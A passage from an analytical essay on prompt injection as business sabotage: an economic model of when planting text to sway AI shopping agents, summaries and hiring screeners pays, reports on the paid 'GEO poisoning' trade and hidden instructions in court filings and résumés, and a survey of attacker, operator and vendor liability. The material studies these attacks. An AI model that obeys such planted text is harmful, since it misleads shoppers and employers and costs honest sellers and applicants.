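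Suppose that each sale earns $10, an attempt costs $5 and has a 10 percent chance of success, and the attacker has a 1 percent chance of a $2,000 penalty. The right-hand side of the condition is then $25. Among ten sellers, sabotage brings an average of about $6 and doesn't pay, while self-promotion brings $45 and does. Between two sellers, sabotage brings $50, so it pays too.

The number of sales gained changes with the number of sellers as follows.

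| Sellers | Sabotaging one rival | Drawing 5 sales from every rival |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 5 |
| 3 | 25 | 10 |
| 4 | 16.7 | 15 |
| 5 | 12.5 | 20 |
| 10 | 5.6 | 45 |

The last column probably understates what promotion earns in a small market, because each rival there has more customers to lose. If promotion brought 45 sales regardless of the number of sellers, sabotage would bring more only in a market with two sellers, and only slightly more. So having few competitors removes the main disadvantage of sabotage, but doesn't make it much better than promotion.

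Konrad (2000), in *Sabotage in Rent-Seeking Contests*, drew the same conclusion about lobbying, calling sabotage a "small number" phenomenon because the saboteur's other rivals also benefit.

### Evidence from elections

Field data on sabotage are scarce outside sport, but political advertising offers a good test because the number of candidates varies. Gandhi, Iorio and Urban, in *Negative Advertising and Political Competition*, studied television advertisements in American primaries for Congress and governor in 2002, 2004 and 2008. Advertisements were more than twice as likely to be negative in two-candidate races as in larger ones. This difference held when the researchers accounted for features of the race and the candidates. Races with five or more serious candidates had almost no advertisements that only attacked.

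*Positive Spillovers from Negative Campaigning*, by Galasso, Nannicini and Nunnari, describes an experiment during a 2015 election for mayor in an Italian town. Volunteers for one of the two main challengers canvassed a third of the 55 precincts with a positive message and another third with a message attacking the incumbent, and did not canvass the rest. The attack raised the vote share of the other main challenger, who had taken no part in it, by 3.7 percentage points. In an online survey with invented candidates, a similar attack did the incumbent little harm and reduced support for the attacker.

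This evidence applies only partly to prompt injection. Voters knew which candidate was attacking and could punish him for it, but a shopper who reads an AI summary doesn't know that anyone has attacked. Planted text therefore avoids the backlash, which makes it more attractive than a negative advertisement. The attacker still has to share the customers the target loses with other rivals.

### Where the model breaks down

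The model assumes that the sellers are equal, total sales are fixed, the target's customers divide evenly, and each attack hits one rival. It also assumes that the attacker cares only about average profit and keeps his gain even if he is caught.

The least realistic of these assumptions is that the target's lost customers divide evenly among its rivals, since a hotel's lost guests may mostly go to its neighbour. If half of the target's 50 lost customers choose the attacker, the attacker gains 25 sales even in a market of ten sellers. An AI assistant that recommends only two kettles could have a similar effect, by narrowing that shopper's choice to two products in a crowded market.

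Assuming that total sales are fixed makes sabotage look more profitable than it is, because a shopper who reads that one kettle is dangerous may decide not to buy a kettle at all. Self-promotion can increase total sales, as it did among the simulated users who approved products they would otherwise have turned down.

Planted text can also harm every rival at once. Chowdhury and Gürtler describe a laboratory experiment in which sabotage reduced the output of all opponents together, and the number of contestants made no difference. Text instructing an AI system to trust no other source similarly affects every other source. The eight bystanders no longer benefit from the attack, because they are targets too. This may be why the examples closest to attacks in the web scans were aimed at everybody else and named no one.

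### Cheap for everyone

Prices are easiest to find in China, where firms openly sell places in AI answers. *生成式引擎优化（GEO）是什么？* (宋 and 王, 2026) reports that a brand may get into an answer for about 2,000 yuan, or roughly $280. Dishonest firms spread poor or false articles that cost from a little over ten yuan to several tens of yuan each. *从9.9投毒到千元承诺包，AI的榜一大哥谁都能当？* (古, 2026) reports packages priced from 9.9 yuan (less than $2) to several thousand yuan.

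These prices cover only an attempt. 古 points out that the same question can get a different answer when the user changes the model, wording or account, so a firm that guarantees a result is selling an unproven chance of one.

Even if success were easy too, the second premise would barely support the argument. Text that praises the attacker's own kettle is no harder to write than text that disparages a rival's, so ease encourages both attacks. It gives a seller no reason to prefer disparaging a rival, which also benefits his other competitors.

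### How often is often enough?

Shopping agents often followed planted text in experiments, but models summarising real web pages rarely did. Even when a model follows the planted text, the target may not lose a sale, and Paeng's results suggest that trying to frame a competitor could help that competitor instead.

But an attack can be profitable even if it rarely succeeds. With two sellers, $500 to gain, a cost of $5 and no risk of a penalty, it breaks even at a success rate of 1 percent. The $20 expected penalty in the example raises that to 5 percent. How often planted text must work therefore depends heavily on the risk of getting caught.

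### Seldom caught, or seldom trying?

*一则AI推荐答案背后的信息博弈* (2026), an investigation by the Beijing newspaper 北京青年报, found that the trade in influencing AI answers had continued after an exposé that March, and that the publicity had made more people aware of it. Lian Yunbo, who works on AI at a Chinese research institute, told the paper that a single article can look like ordinary marketing, and that the common purpose is visible only when the whole batch of articles is viewed together. AI answers also change from day to day, so evidence is hard to collect and reproduce. Fu Zhong, a former prosecutor, said that few cases had been pursued, partly because local enforcers were still learning about the practice.

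The competition-law scholars 陈 and 朱 (2026) add in *厘清GEO“优化”与“投毒”边界* that nobody can fully observe how material gets from several platforms into a model's answer.

Most of this evidence concerns false or promotional articles. An instruction to disparage a named company would be harder to explain innocently. That company would also have a strong reason to investigate, whereas the harm from self-promotion may be spread across so many competitors that none of them looks for the cause. Someone who attacks a rival is therefore probably more likely to get caught than someone who uses the same method for self-promotion.

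The lack of known culprits is also weak support for the fourth premise, because we would expect it whether many people attacked without being identified or hardly anyone attacked.

Penalties do seem to matter when people expect them. Chowdhury and Gürtler cite a study of judo, where acts of obstruction increased after a 2009 rule change let competitors commit one without a penalty.

### Two hotels, two finalists, two bidders

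If the model is right, deliberate attacks are most likely between the only two sellers in a local market, two finalists for one job, or a few bidders for one contract. In each case, the attacker has a good chance of getting whatever the target loses. When rivals are unequal, theory and most experiments suggest that the strongest one will attract the most sabotage.

The attacker is also easier to identify when there are few competitors. If AI assistants suddenly start criticizing one of the town's two hotels, its owner will suspect the other hotel and can retaliate without proof. In laboratory contests, people retaliated when they knew who had sabotaged them, and the threat of retaliation discouraged sabotage.

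Local duopolies are probably the most exposed of the three, because anyone can post a review under a false name. Finalists and bidders mostly submit documents under their own names, and a person is likely to read the few remaining submissions closely. A large contract could still justify the risk for a bidder, particularly if the buyer lets an AI system compare the bids.

### Attackers with other motives

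The number of sellers matters much less when the attacker doesn't want the target's customers. An extortionist collects the whole payment however many competitors the target has. The reported extortion cases involve one-star reviews, and planted text may work less well. AI answers vary anyway, so the target can't easily tell whether the threat is real, and the extortionist can't reliably promise that the harm will stop once he is paid.

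Someone who takes revenge wants the harm for its own sake. Chowdhury and Gürtler exclude punishment and plain nastiness from their definition of sabotage because the person responsible need not expect any material benefit. Satisfaction could be counted as part of *G*, but nobody outside the quarrel could estimate it. Revenge can also be mixed with material motives, as when the consultants who bribed Amazon's staff attacked some sellers partly to settle scores.

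Some people plant falsehoods because they oppose AI companies. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) describes a Reddit group about data poisoning that attracted 46,000 followers between January and August. It reports that such groups once got DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to state that Donald Trump had died of rabies. The groups lied about Trump only to discredit the AI system. An unknown person or small business would find it much harder to correct such a lie.

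Selling sabotage as a service changes the calculation because the seller earns a fee whether or not the attack works. The client decides whether to buy, and he may badly overestimate *s*. 北京青年报 (Beijing Youth Daily) reports that providers demonstrate success by asking an AI system about the client before and after the work. They count an answer that mentions the client as basic delivery, though it doesn't show that he gained a customer. Firms that offer to smear competitors could offer the same kind of proof, so attacks could become common even if clients lose money on them.

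### Cheaper agents and more attackers

AI agents can write and post text, then check the results, for much less than people would charge. When an article already costs only a few dollars, the saving makes little difference to a single attack, but it matters more to someone who wants to attack all his competitors.

In the ten-seller model, sabotaging each of the nine rivals separately brings the attacker 9 × 5.6, or about 50 sales, slightly more than the 45 from promotion. At $5 an attempt, he would pay nine times as much for about the same gain. If agents cut the cost almost to zero, that disadvantage disappears, but he still has nine targets who might find him. At the earlier rates, his expected penalties come to $180 against an average gain of $50. Detection and penalties would then be the main reasons not to attack every rival. Agents could also help targets and marketplaces search for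 planted text, which may raise the chance of getting caught.

Each attacker should gain less as the number of attackers grows, which is what happened in the experiments on hiring and AI search. But the number may keep growing anyway, because a seller who holds back can still do better by joining in. More attacks would give operators a stronger reason to investigate but less time for each case.

### Which harm is likeliest to grow

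Diversion will probably grow the most. It requires no wish to harm anyone, since a seller who steers agents towards his own product takes the sale from another seller as a side effect. Companies have already tried to plant mentions of themselves in assistants' memories, and opportunities for diversion will increase as people let agents do more of their buying.

Displacement is likely to remain common, but it is less certain to grow. Hidden text in résumés had become less frequent by late 2025, and employers can reject applicants they catch using it.

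Disparagement will probably grow more slowly, mainly through false claims and where a business has one or two close competitors. If this forecast proves too low, the most likely reason is that sabotage is being sold as a service.

Framing is the least likely to spread, because the attacker has to know in advance that the system will blame the brand.

Two findings would overturn this ranking. If new shopping agents, tested against careful attackers in realistic stores, followed planted text as rarely as models do when summarising web pages, diversion could not grow much. And if a marketplace searched its reviews and listings and found more planted text disparaging competitors than promoting the writer's own products, disparagement should rank first.

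## The legal position of the person who plants the text

An attacker's legal risk depends partly on what the target could win in court. No US court seems to have decided a lawsuit by a third party harmed by planted text, so a target would have to rely on older laws against false statements and unfair competition. The table gives a simplified view of the main ones. Details vary between countries and between US states.

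| Claim | What the target must prove | Usually the hardest part |
|---|---|---|
| Defamation | Someone at least carelessly told others a false fact about him that hurt his reputation | That a person received it, and not only a machine |
| Trade libel, called malicious falsehood in England | Someone made a false statement about his goods or business, knowing it was false or not caring, and it cost him money | Which sales he lost because of it |
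| False advertising under section 43(a) of the Lanham Act, a US federal law | A competitor's advertising contained a false statement about either side's products that tended to deceive customers, was likely to affect what they bought, and cost the target sales or goodwill | That the planted text counts as advertising |
| Interference with business relations | Someone deliberately and wrongfully disrupted a contract or a likely sale, causing a loss | Which customer, and how much profit |
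| Fraud | Someone knowingly lied to him, and he relied on the lie to his cost | That he relied on it himself |

The closest rulings concern companies accused of clicking on a competitor's advertisements to use up its budget. In those cases too, the company allegedly fed false signals to a system that someone else ran, and the competitor bore the loss.

### When only a machine reads the lie

Defamation law requires "publication", meaning that the false statement reached at least one person other than its target. An accusation in a visible review ordinarily meets this requirement. If the attacker hides the accusation so that only an AI assistant reads it, and the assistant ignores it, it has probably not been published in this sense, though no court seems to have decided the point.

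The attacker's position changes if the assistant tells a shopper that a rival's kettle is unsafe, because she has now received the accusation. Someone who starts a falsehood is generally liable for repetitions he intended or should have expected. The attacker might reply that the assistant wrote the sentence. That is a weak defence if he supplied the accusation, but a better one if he only asked for criticism and the assistant made up the rest. In the 2023 demonstration, Bing Chat produced evidence against *The New York Times* that the researchers hadn't scripted.

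An instruction to leave the kettle out of an answer is harder to treat as defamation or trade libel, because it makes no claim that could be false. The kettle's maker would have to rely on interference or unfair competition.

False advertising law is hard to apply to false statements made to machines. In *Motogolf.com, LLC v. Top Shelf Golf, LLC* (2022), an online golf shop argued that a competitor had falsely presented itself as a customer by clicking on the shop's advertisements. The federal district court in Nevada dismissed the claim because the supposed statement never reached consumers and wasn't about either company's products. A planted accusation that an AI system repeats to shoppers would overcome both objections, but the target would still have to show that the text was a competitor's advertising and that it reached enough potential buyers. A single review hardly qualifies, though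 a court might decide differently if an assistant had repeated it to thousands of shoppers.

Text that customers never see can support a related claim, over confusion about who is offering a service. *Fifth Circuit Says Keyword Ads Could Contribute to Initial Interest Confusion (UGH)* (Goldman, 2021) describes a personal injury lawyer's lawsuit against a referral service that bought advertisements triggered by searches for his name. The appeals court let the case continue and compared such advertisements to meta tags, the descriptions in a web page's code that search engines read and visitors normally don't. Goldman, a law professor, rejects the comparison. Even if the comparison is right, the case is about confusing customers through a trademark, so it is more relevant to text posing as a company's official website than to text that calls a kettle dangerous.

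The Nevada court quoted a Supreme Court ruling that the injury in false advertising normally comes from deceived consumers who take their business elsewhere. If planted text makes an agent that buys on its own choose a different kettle, and the shopper never learns why, she hasn't believed anything false about the first one. A court could treat the agent's mistake as hers, but that would be a new step.

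### Customers who can't be named

The natural claim for diversion is interference with business relations, which comes in two forms. The form that protects existing contracts is of little use to most sellers. In *WickFire, L.L.C. v. Laura Woodruff* (2021), the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit held that Texas law requires the interference to have caused someone to break a contract. A shopper who hasn't yet ordered a kettle has no contract with its maker, so diverting that shopper doesn't meet this requirement.

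The other form protects sales that would probably have happened, and courts disagree about how precisely a seller must identify the lost customers. In *Satmodo, LLC v. Whenever Communications, LLC* (2017), a satellite phone company argued that a known percentage of genuine clicks would have become sales if a competitor hadn't used up its advertising budget. The federal court in Southern California dismissed that claim because the company couldn't point to any identifiable customer. Proskauer's *Online Golf Store’s Computer Access Claim against Competitor Fails* describes an earlier ruling in the golf case, in which the Nevada court let a similar claim proceed for a class of likely customers.

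Shopping agents could make a lost sale easier to prove than clicks did. An agent's logs may record which products it compared, what text it read and which shopper it was working for. A seller with those logs could identify the customer they lost, but would first have to get the logs from the company running the agent.

He would also have to prove the amount of his loss. WickFire and its competitor TriMax both placed search advertisements for merchants. According to Goldman's *Catching Up On Some Recent Click Fraud Rulings*, the jury heard that TriMax's side had clicked on WickFire's advertisements 4,080 times over several months. It awarded WickFire $2,318,000, of which $334,000 was for a six-month delay to a new website. The appeals court reversed the whole award. It rejected the $334,000 because WickFire's expert testified that he had calculated the lost profits but didn't explain how,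 and the rest because WickFire hadn't proved that anyone broke a contract.

Unfair competition law can be easier to satisfy, but its remedies are more limited. The satellite phone company's claim under California's law survived because the court thought that pushing a main competitor out of the market for part of each day could violate the spirit of antitrust law. But under that law the company could win only an order telling the defendant to stop. Such an order might prevent further losses for a seller whom an AI system has stopped recommending, but it wouldn't compensate the seller for earlier ones.

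### Text made to look like the target's

The WickFire case is also the closest precedent for framing. WickFire accused TriMax of creating advertisements that carried WickFire's tracking number and broke merchants' rules, so that WickFire would appear to have broken them. One of WickFire's founders testified that some merchants stopped working with the company as a result. The jury found that TriMax had misrepresented WickFire as the source of the advertisements in a way likely to cause confusion. This violates a different part of section 43(a), but the jury awarded no damages for it.

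The same claim could cover planted text that purports to come from a company. An anonymous blog post praising a brand of earbuds is harder to bring a claim over because it contains no statement about who wrote it. If an AI system then avoids the brand, it may have drawn the false conclusion itself. Defamation also fits poorly because praise doesn't normally damage anyone's reputation. Malicious falsehood fits better because it doesn't require an insulting statement, but the brand must still identify something false in the text and connect it to lost sales.

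Many US courts require a person suing for fraud to have relied on the lie himself. The brand would therefore struggle to sue the forger for fraud, because it lost sales without believing the forged evidence. The operator did believe it and could sue, but has probably lost very little.

### Praise for oneself

An applicant who plants praise in his own résumé has normally said nothing about the people he displaces, so they can't sue him for defamation. Text that criticizes "the other applicants" doesn't name anyone, which makes it hard for any one of them to claim that it is about them in particular.

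An interference claim is unlikely to succeed either. Suppose an employer interviews the top five applicants for one job, and a manipulator pushes someone from fifth place to sixth. If the original top five were equally good, the displaced applicant lost a one-in-five chance of the job, so he can't show that he would probably have got it.

The manipulator is dishonest mainly towards the employer, who can reject him, or perhaps dismiss him if the text is discovered later. If he invented qualifications, the employer may also have a claim for fraud, but none of these responses gets the displaced applicant an interview.

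### Is it hacking?

Most US computer-misuse lawsuits rely on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a federal anti-hacking law that also lets victims sue. Targets of click attacks have had little success with it. The Nevada court dismissed the golf shop's claims over clicks. It reasoned that anyone may visit a public website or click on a public advertisement, so the competitor hadn't accessed anything without authorisation.

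The satellite phone company came closer to succeeding. It had sent a letter demanding that the clicking stop and had blocked its competitor's internet addresses, and it alleged that the competitor switched addresses to get around the block. The court thought those allegations could show unauthorised access, but it dismissed the claim, with permission to try again, because the complaint described access to search engines and not to the company's own computers.

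In 2020, a Delaware magistrate judge held in *Juju v. Native Media* that click fraud violated the CFAA, according to the law firm Poyner Spruill. Juju paid the defendants, who were not its competitors, for each click, so false clicks increased what it owed them.

The law covers planted text even less clearly than it covers clicks. When an attacker posts a review, the AI system fetches it, and the attacker never enters the system. According to the digital-rights group EFF, a federal appeals court held that Perplexity was unlikely to be liable for its shopping assistant's visits to Amazon, because users operate the assistant and Perplexity itself doesn't access Amazon's computers. On that reasoning, someone who only leaves text for another company's assistant to read has even less to do with the access than Perplexity did. Violating a website's rules against fake reviews isn't enough by itself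 to break that law either.

One part of the CFAA doesn't depend on access. It covers anyone who knowingly transmits a "program, information, code, or command" and thereby intentionally causes damage without authorisation. An instruction to an AI system could arguably be such a command. But the law defines damage as harm to the integrity or availability of data or a system, and the California court held that lost sales and wasted advertising money don't count as damage. The target would have to argue that a corrupted product summary is damaged data, which is possible but untested.

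### The rule on fake reviews

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can penalise some attackers without showing that an AI system followed their instructions. Its 2024 *Trade Regulation Rule on the Use of Consumer Reviews and Testimonials*, in force since that October, bans buying and selling fake reviews, whether positive or negative. It also bans paying for reviews on condition that they are positive or negative, which can cover payments to real customers. Fenwick's *The FTC Cracks Down on Fake Reviews with New Rule* warns businesses against buying negative reviews of competitors' products.

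A kettle maker that bought a fake review containing planted text would break the FTC's rule on fake reviews, even if every AI system ignored the text. The rule wouldn't normally cover an instruction on an ordinary web page, because that isn't a review. Competitors can't sue under the rule and can only report the attack to the FTC, which may not act.

The penalties are high enough to deter people if the FTC imposes them. Venable's *FTC Signals Heightened Enforcement of New Consumer Review Rule* (2025) gives a maximum of $53,088 per violation. Six fake reviews bought at $30 each could bring penalties of about $319,000 if each counted as a separate violation. In the earlier example of two sellers, an attack costs $5 and brings in $50 on average, so a single maximum penalty would make it unprofitable if the chance of paying it exceeded about one in 1,200.

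So far the FTC has mostly issued warnings under its Consumer Reviews Rule. On December 22, 2025, it sent letters to ten companies it didn't publicly name, as KJK's *FTC Consumer Review Rule Enforcement* (2026) reports. Inside Privacy's *FTC Issues Warning Letters for Violations of Consumer Reviews Rule* calls this the first public enforcement action under the rule. The letters weren't findings of wrongdoing, and there seems to have been no public penalty by August 2026.

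### Lawyers and litigants

Courts have punished planted text most readily when they found it in documents filed with them. On May 12, 2026, a labour court in Parauapebas, Brazil, fined two lawyers whose petition contained hidden instructions for AI systems. The likeliest target was the employer whom the lawyers' client was suing, because the instructions were to write a superficial reply that left the documents unchallenged, and the opposing side is the one that replies to a petition. Mintz's *AI Prompt Injections*, however, describes the text as aimed at the court's AI tools.

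In *Quando a petição vira armadilha*, Sagin explains the ruling for Brazilian lawyers. The employer hadn't responded to the lawsuit, so the text had nothing to influence, but the court held that the offence was complete as soon as the lawyers filed the petition. It fined them 10 percent of the amount claimed, about 84,250 reais, which was half the legal maximum. The money went to the federal government. Sagin notes that another provision lets a court award an opponent compensation for losses caused by bad-faith litigation, but here the text had caused none.

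The Connecticut judge who sanctioned Matthew Elliott that August took a similar view of failed attempts. Bush and Gray (2026), in *AI Prompt-Injection Hacking Creates Emerging Legal Risks*, reported in September that this appeared to be the first US decision to punish planted text aimed at a court. The judge relied on the rule that people who file documents certify their good faith. According to Search Engine Journal, he objected to the secrecy because the other side must be able to see and answer anything put forward to influence a decision. Holland & Hart's *Hidden in Plain Sight* reports that he took away Elliott's right to file electronically, so Elliott now files on paper.

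These courts were protecting their own proceedings, so they could punish an attempt that harmed nobody. Their rulings establish that planting text can be serious misconduct, but they offer little help to a kettle maker who wants compensation. A seller who sues a competitor for damages has to prove a loss, as WickFire found.

### OpenEvidence and Pathway

The best-known American lawsuit between companies over prompt injection concerns direct injection. In February 2025, OpenEvidence, which runs a medical AI system, sued its competitor Pathway Medical for computer fraud, breach of contract and unfair competition, among other claims. It alleged that Pathway used stolen credentials to access the system and typed in dozens of prompt injections to extract trade secrets. Pathway asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing in its *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion to Dismiss* (2025) that the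 trade-secret and computer-fraud claims failed.

The court never decided the question because OpenEvidence dropped the case that October, after Doximity, another competitor, bought Pathway. OpenEvidence kept the right to refile. Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025) reports that OpenEvidence planned to pursue the same allegations in its existing lawsuit against Doximity. OpenEvidence also settled a third lawsuit, against Veracity Health. The court in the Doximity case does not seem to have ruled yet on whether prompt injection is unlawful.

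A ruling for OpenEvidence would help victims of planted text only a little. Pathway allegedly logged in to the system it attacked, which OpenEvidence owned. Someone who plants a review that harms a seller doesn't log in to the seller's system or attack a system the seller owns.

### Who wrote it?

The Parauapebas court held the lawyers responsible for everything in the petition they had signed, but text planted on a website rarely names its author. A target may be able to get a court order to disclose the account details, but the attacker may have given false ones, and US courts often require evidence that a claim has merit before they unmask an anonymous writer.

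Suspicion isn't enough even to get a lawsuit started. The golf shop also claimed that its competitor had crashed its website, noting that the crash followed its second letter demanding that the competitor stop clicking. The court dismissed this claim because the crash could have had other causes, including a hardware failure. Because the shop's claims in effect alleged fraud, it also had to set out "the who, what, when, where, and how". A seller who knows only that an AI assistant has acted against his interests can hardly meet that standard.

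Several people may have gained from the attack, so gain alone may not identify who planted the text. Suppose there is an even chance that the attacker was a competitor rather than an extortionist or someone with a grudge. If the target is one of ten equal sellers, the chance that any particular competitor did it is about 6 percent. If there are only two sellers, the chance is 50 percent, and a civil court normally requires more than that. The target needs evidence that connects one competitor to the text, such as payment records, drafts, a message to an agency or a login from the competitor's office. The satellite phone company, for instance, traced some of the clicks to three cities where its competitor had offices.

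Someone can also benefit from text that he neither wrote nor ordered. In 2026, the Tribunal Regional do Trabalho da 5ª Região, a Brazilian labour appeal court, found hidden text in an appeal that asked AI systems to grant everything the appellant wanted. The judge in charge of the case wanted to fine both the appellant and his lawyer, but her two colleagues outvoted her because the appellant had taken no part in planting the text. The court fined only the lawyer and asked the federal police to investigate him for possible computer intrusion or procedural fraud. The appellant then won part of his appeal on the evidence.

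If a company hires an agency to improve its standing in AI answers, and the agency disparages a competitor without telling the company, the company could be in the same position as that client. The company would be much harder to excuse if it asked for the attack, or knew about it and kept paying the agency.

In a framing case, asking who benefits points to the wrong person, just as the tracking number on TriMax's advertisements pointed to WickFire.

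## The legal position of the companies that run and supply the AI system

When nobody can identify the person who planted the text, the target may still know which AI system harmed him. He can then find the operator and the vendor, the company that supplied the system, and both usually have enough money to pay damages. Neither wrote the text, and whether they have to pay depends largely on what the target lost. Some courts now hold companies responsible for false statements by their AI systems, but the law gives much less help to a target who has only lost a sale or an interview.

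### The operator as a fellow victim

An operator can fairly argue that the attacker deceived it too. Prompt injection may never have a complete fix, and a system that treats all incoming text as suspect will shut out honest newcomers. If operators owed damages to everyone harmed by outside text their systems process, they would face claims of unpredictable size from people they had never dealt with.

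The target can reply that the operator chose, usually to save money, to let text from strangers influence a decision about someone else. The operator can also test the system, check what it read and pay for precautions, none of which the target can do.

Much of this dispute is about foreseeability. A stranger's deliberate wrongdoing often relieves a careless company of liability. But under the Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of US case law, the company can still be liable if its conduct was careless because it created the risk of that wrongdoing. For example, a garage that leaves customers' keys in unlocked cars can't avoid liability by blaming the thief who takes one.

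Operators have less excuse every year for not knowing about indirect prompt injection. Researchers demonstrated it publicly in 2023, and by August 2026 employers' own lawyers were warning them about it. In Mintz's *The Risks of AI Prompt Injections in the Workplace*, the employment lawyer Kevin Kim advises employers to ask vendors how they detect planted text. Ohio Employer Law Blog's *If you don't know about prompt injection yet, you need to* tells them to treat every résumé as untrusted and not to let AI reject applicants by itself. Its author admits to having only just learned the phrase, which suggests that an employer could plead ignorance more plausibly in 2024 than now.

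Knowing about a risk doesn't oblige a company to prevent it at any price. US courts sometimes describe reasonable care with a formula from a 1947 case about a drifting barge. A company is careless if it skips a precaution for which

*B* < *p* × *L*

where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *p* is the chance of harm without it and *L* is the size of the loss.

At the rate found in the hireEZ résumés, a job with 100 applicants has about a 7 percent chance of receiving a résumé with a planted instruction. Suppose half of these instructions push another applicant off a shortlist of five, and the job is worth $20,000 more to her than her alternatives. Her place on the shortlist gave her a one-in-five chance of the job, which is worth $4,000, so the expected loss is 0.07 × 0.5 × $4,000, or $140 per vacancy. An automatic check for hidden text should cost far less than that, so an employer would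 struggle to justify skipping it.

Even then, the target may lose, because US courts generally don't make a careless company compensate a stranger who lost money but suffered no injury or property damage. In the Southern California Gas Leak Cases (2019), local businesses lost customers when a gas leak drove thousands of residents from their homes. California's highest court denied the businesses compensation, even though their losses were foreseeable.

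One common justification for this rule is that such losses often cancel out, because a customer who leaves one shop will spend the money at another. The same is true of a diverted kettle order. But that is a poor reason to deny the first seller compensation if the second got the order by cheating, and courts would have to make an exception to the rule to award it.

### Workday and the vendor as agent

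The best-known US lawsuit over AI hiring tools concerns discrimination, not prompt injection. In February 2023, Derek Mobley sued Workday, whose software many employers use to handle job applications, alleging that its screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability. Workday replied that it only supplied software.

The federal court in Northern California let the case continue in July 2024. According to Seyfarth's *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), the court rejected the claim that Workday was an employment agency but accepted that it could be liable as the employers' agent. Proskauer's *Job Applicants Algorithmic Bias Discrimination Lawsuit Survives Motion to Dismiss* explains that the judge saw no meaningful difference between a person and a program making the decision, since employers could otherwise hand discriminatory decisions to software and its maker would escape liability. A company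 that only sells the spreadsheet an employer uses to sort applicants is not an agent, because the employer has not delegated any of its work.

In June 2026, the same court also allowed claims under California's employment law. *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* reports that under this law a vendor is directly liable for its own part in the screening, whether or not its customers are liable. The law may also protect applicants in other states if the vendor runs its tools from California.

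These rulings only allow the claims to proceed. On November 10, 2026, Workday asked the judge to deny the case class-action status and break up a group of more than 15,000 people who had joined the age claim. A hearing on both requests is due on March 9, 2027, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Workday argues that for most of the group, there is no evidence that its AI ever scored them. It adds that the applicants described the same rejections and silence from nearly 500 employers that hadn't switched on a disputed feature as from the 112 that had.

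A displaced applicant would have the same difficulty showing that the AI system played any part in her rejection. The agency ruling would help her if the vendor argued that it only supplied a tool, but she would still have to identify a law that the vendor had broken. Discrimination law forbids decisions based on traits such as race and age, and some practices that disadvantage one such group more than others without good reason. It doesn't forbid mistakes in general, so she would have no claim under it if a manipulator took her place for reasons unconnected with those traits.

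Age discrimination may be an exception. If younger applicants plant text more often than older ones, a screener that follows the planted text will tend to rank older applicants lower. Older applicants could argue that this weakness has a discriminatory effect. They would need statistics to support the argument, but nobody seems to have measured whether age affects how often applicants plant text. Workday says the data disclosed in the Mobley case don't include applicants' ages.

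### Eightfold and the accuracy of a score

A newer lawsuit doesn't require applicants to prove discrimination. In January 2026, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik sued Eightfold, whose hiring platform rates applicants from 0 to 5 on their likelihood of success. They allege that Eightfold secretly gathered information such as social media profiles and location data, and argue that this makes its scores "consumer reports" under the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA), a 1970 US law that covers background checks as well as credit. Fisher Phillips' *Job Applicants Sue AI Screening Company for FCRA Violations* suggests that this could be the first lawsuit to allege FCRA violations involving an AI tool.

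Eightfold argues that it is a software company and doesn't compile files on applicants from outside sources, as MLex's *Eightfold AI files reply in support of dismissing US privacy case* (2026) reports. On August 4, 2026, the court heard Eightfold's request to dismiss the case. The court had not ruled by about the beginning of September, according to Epstein Becker Green's *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026* (2026), and seems not to have ruled since.

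A win for the applicants would impose substantial duties. The law firm ZwillGen lists reasonable procedures to ensure the greatest possible accuracy, a process for disputing errors, and notices to applicants before and after an employer acts on a score. An applicant could then see the report in time to object to it.

Whether the accuracy duty would help with planted text depends on how the system works, because the duty covers information about the person whom the report describes. Suppose a screener scores each résumé separately, giving one applicant 3.8 and another 4.9 because he planted text in his. Her report is still accurate, and she can't dispute his inaccurate one. If her report instead ranks her sixth of ten, she could argue that the ranking is false information about her, though a vendor would answer that it accurately reflects what the system produced.

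A harmed applicant has the strongest case when planted text makes the system write something false about her. In Wirth's experiment, text planted in a cashier's résumé led a model to argue against a much better applicant. If such an argument included a factual error and went to an employer as a consumer report, it would be close to the kind of mistake consumer reporting law was meant to prevent. The vendor could still defend itself by showing that its procedures were reasonable.

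### Lawsuits over false answers

Operators have most reason to worry about lawsuits over disparagement. In most of the known cases, the AI system apparently confused two people or misread a source. None of the cases seems to involve planted text, but the courts must answer questions that planted text would also raise.

OpenAI won the first major US ruling on AI-generated defamation. In 2023, a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and it falsely stated that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. The journalist soon realised this was wrong and didn't publish it. In May 2025, a Georgia state court rejected Walters' claim for several independent reasons. It found that a reasonable reader who had seen ChatGPT's warnings about errors and knew what the journalist knew would not have taken the answer as fact. Walters hadn't shown that OpenAI was negligent, let alone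 that it knew the statement was false or seriously doubted it, which he had to show as a public figure. He also admitted that he had suffered no actual harm.

A kettle maker would be in a better position on some of these points. Its customers may believe the answer and buy something else, and if it is not a public figure, negligence is normally enough for defamation. But if the false statement concerns only the kettle and not the maker's honesty, the claim is for trade libel, which requires that the operator knew the statement was false or was indifferent to its truth. An operator fooled by the attacker normally meets neither condition.

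Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google in 2025 after AI Overviews, the summaries above Google's search results, included the false claim that the state's attorney general was suing the company for deceptive sales practices. He had sued other solar businesses. Wolf River says that customers cancelled contracts, and it is seeking at least $110 million. No court seems to have ruled yet on whether Google is liable.

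James Keene's lawsuit against Google shows why a complaint to the operator matters. Keene alleges that Google's AI Overviews falsely stated that he was serving a life sentence for murder. A federal judge in Illinois let part of his case proceed in September 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports that he accuses Google in his new complaint of publishing false statements until late that month, long after he says he told the company they were wrong. The allegations remain unproven.

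An operator whose AI system repeats a planted lie once may have been reasonably careful, but if the system keeps repeating the lie after a detailed complaint, the operator can hardly claim that it had no reason to doubt the answers. A target should therefore complain in writing and save copies of them.

When an accusation comes from planted text, operators can also defend themselves by pointing to the page that made it, which they cannot do when a model invents one. Under US law, however, someone who repeats a libel is usually as liable as the person who first published it. Some courts excuse newspapers that reprint a story from a reputable news agency if they had no reason to doubt it. An operator may be careless if it treats an anonymous review as equally reliable.

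### Does section 230 protect an AI summary?

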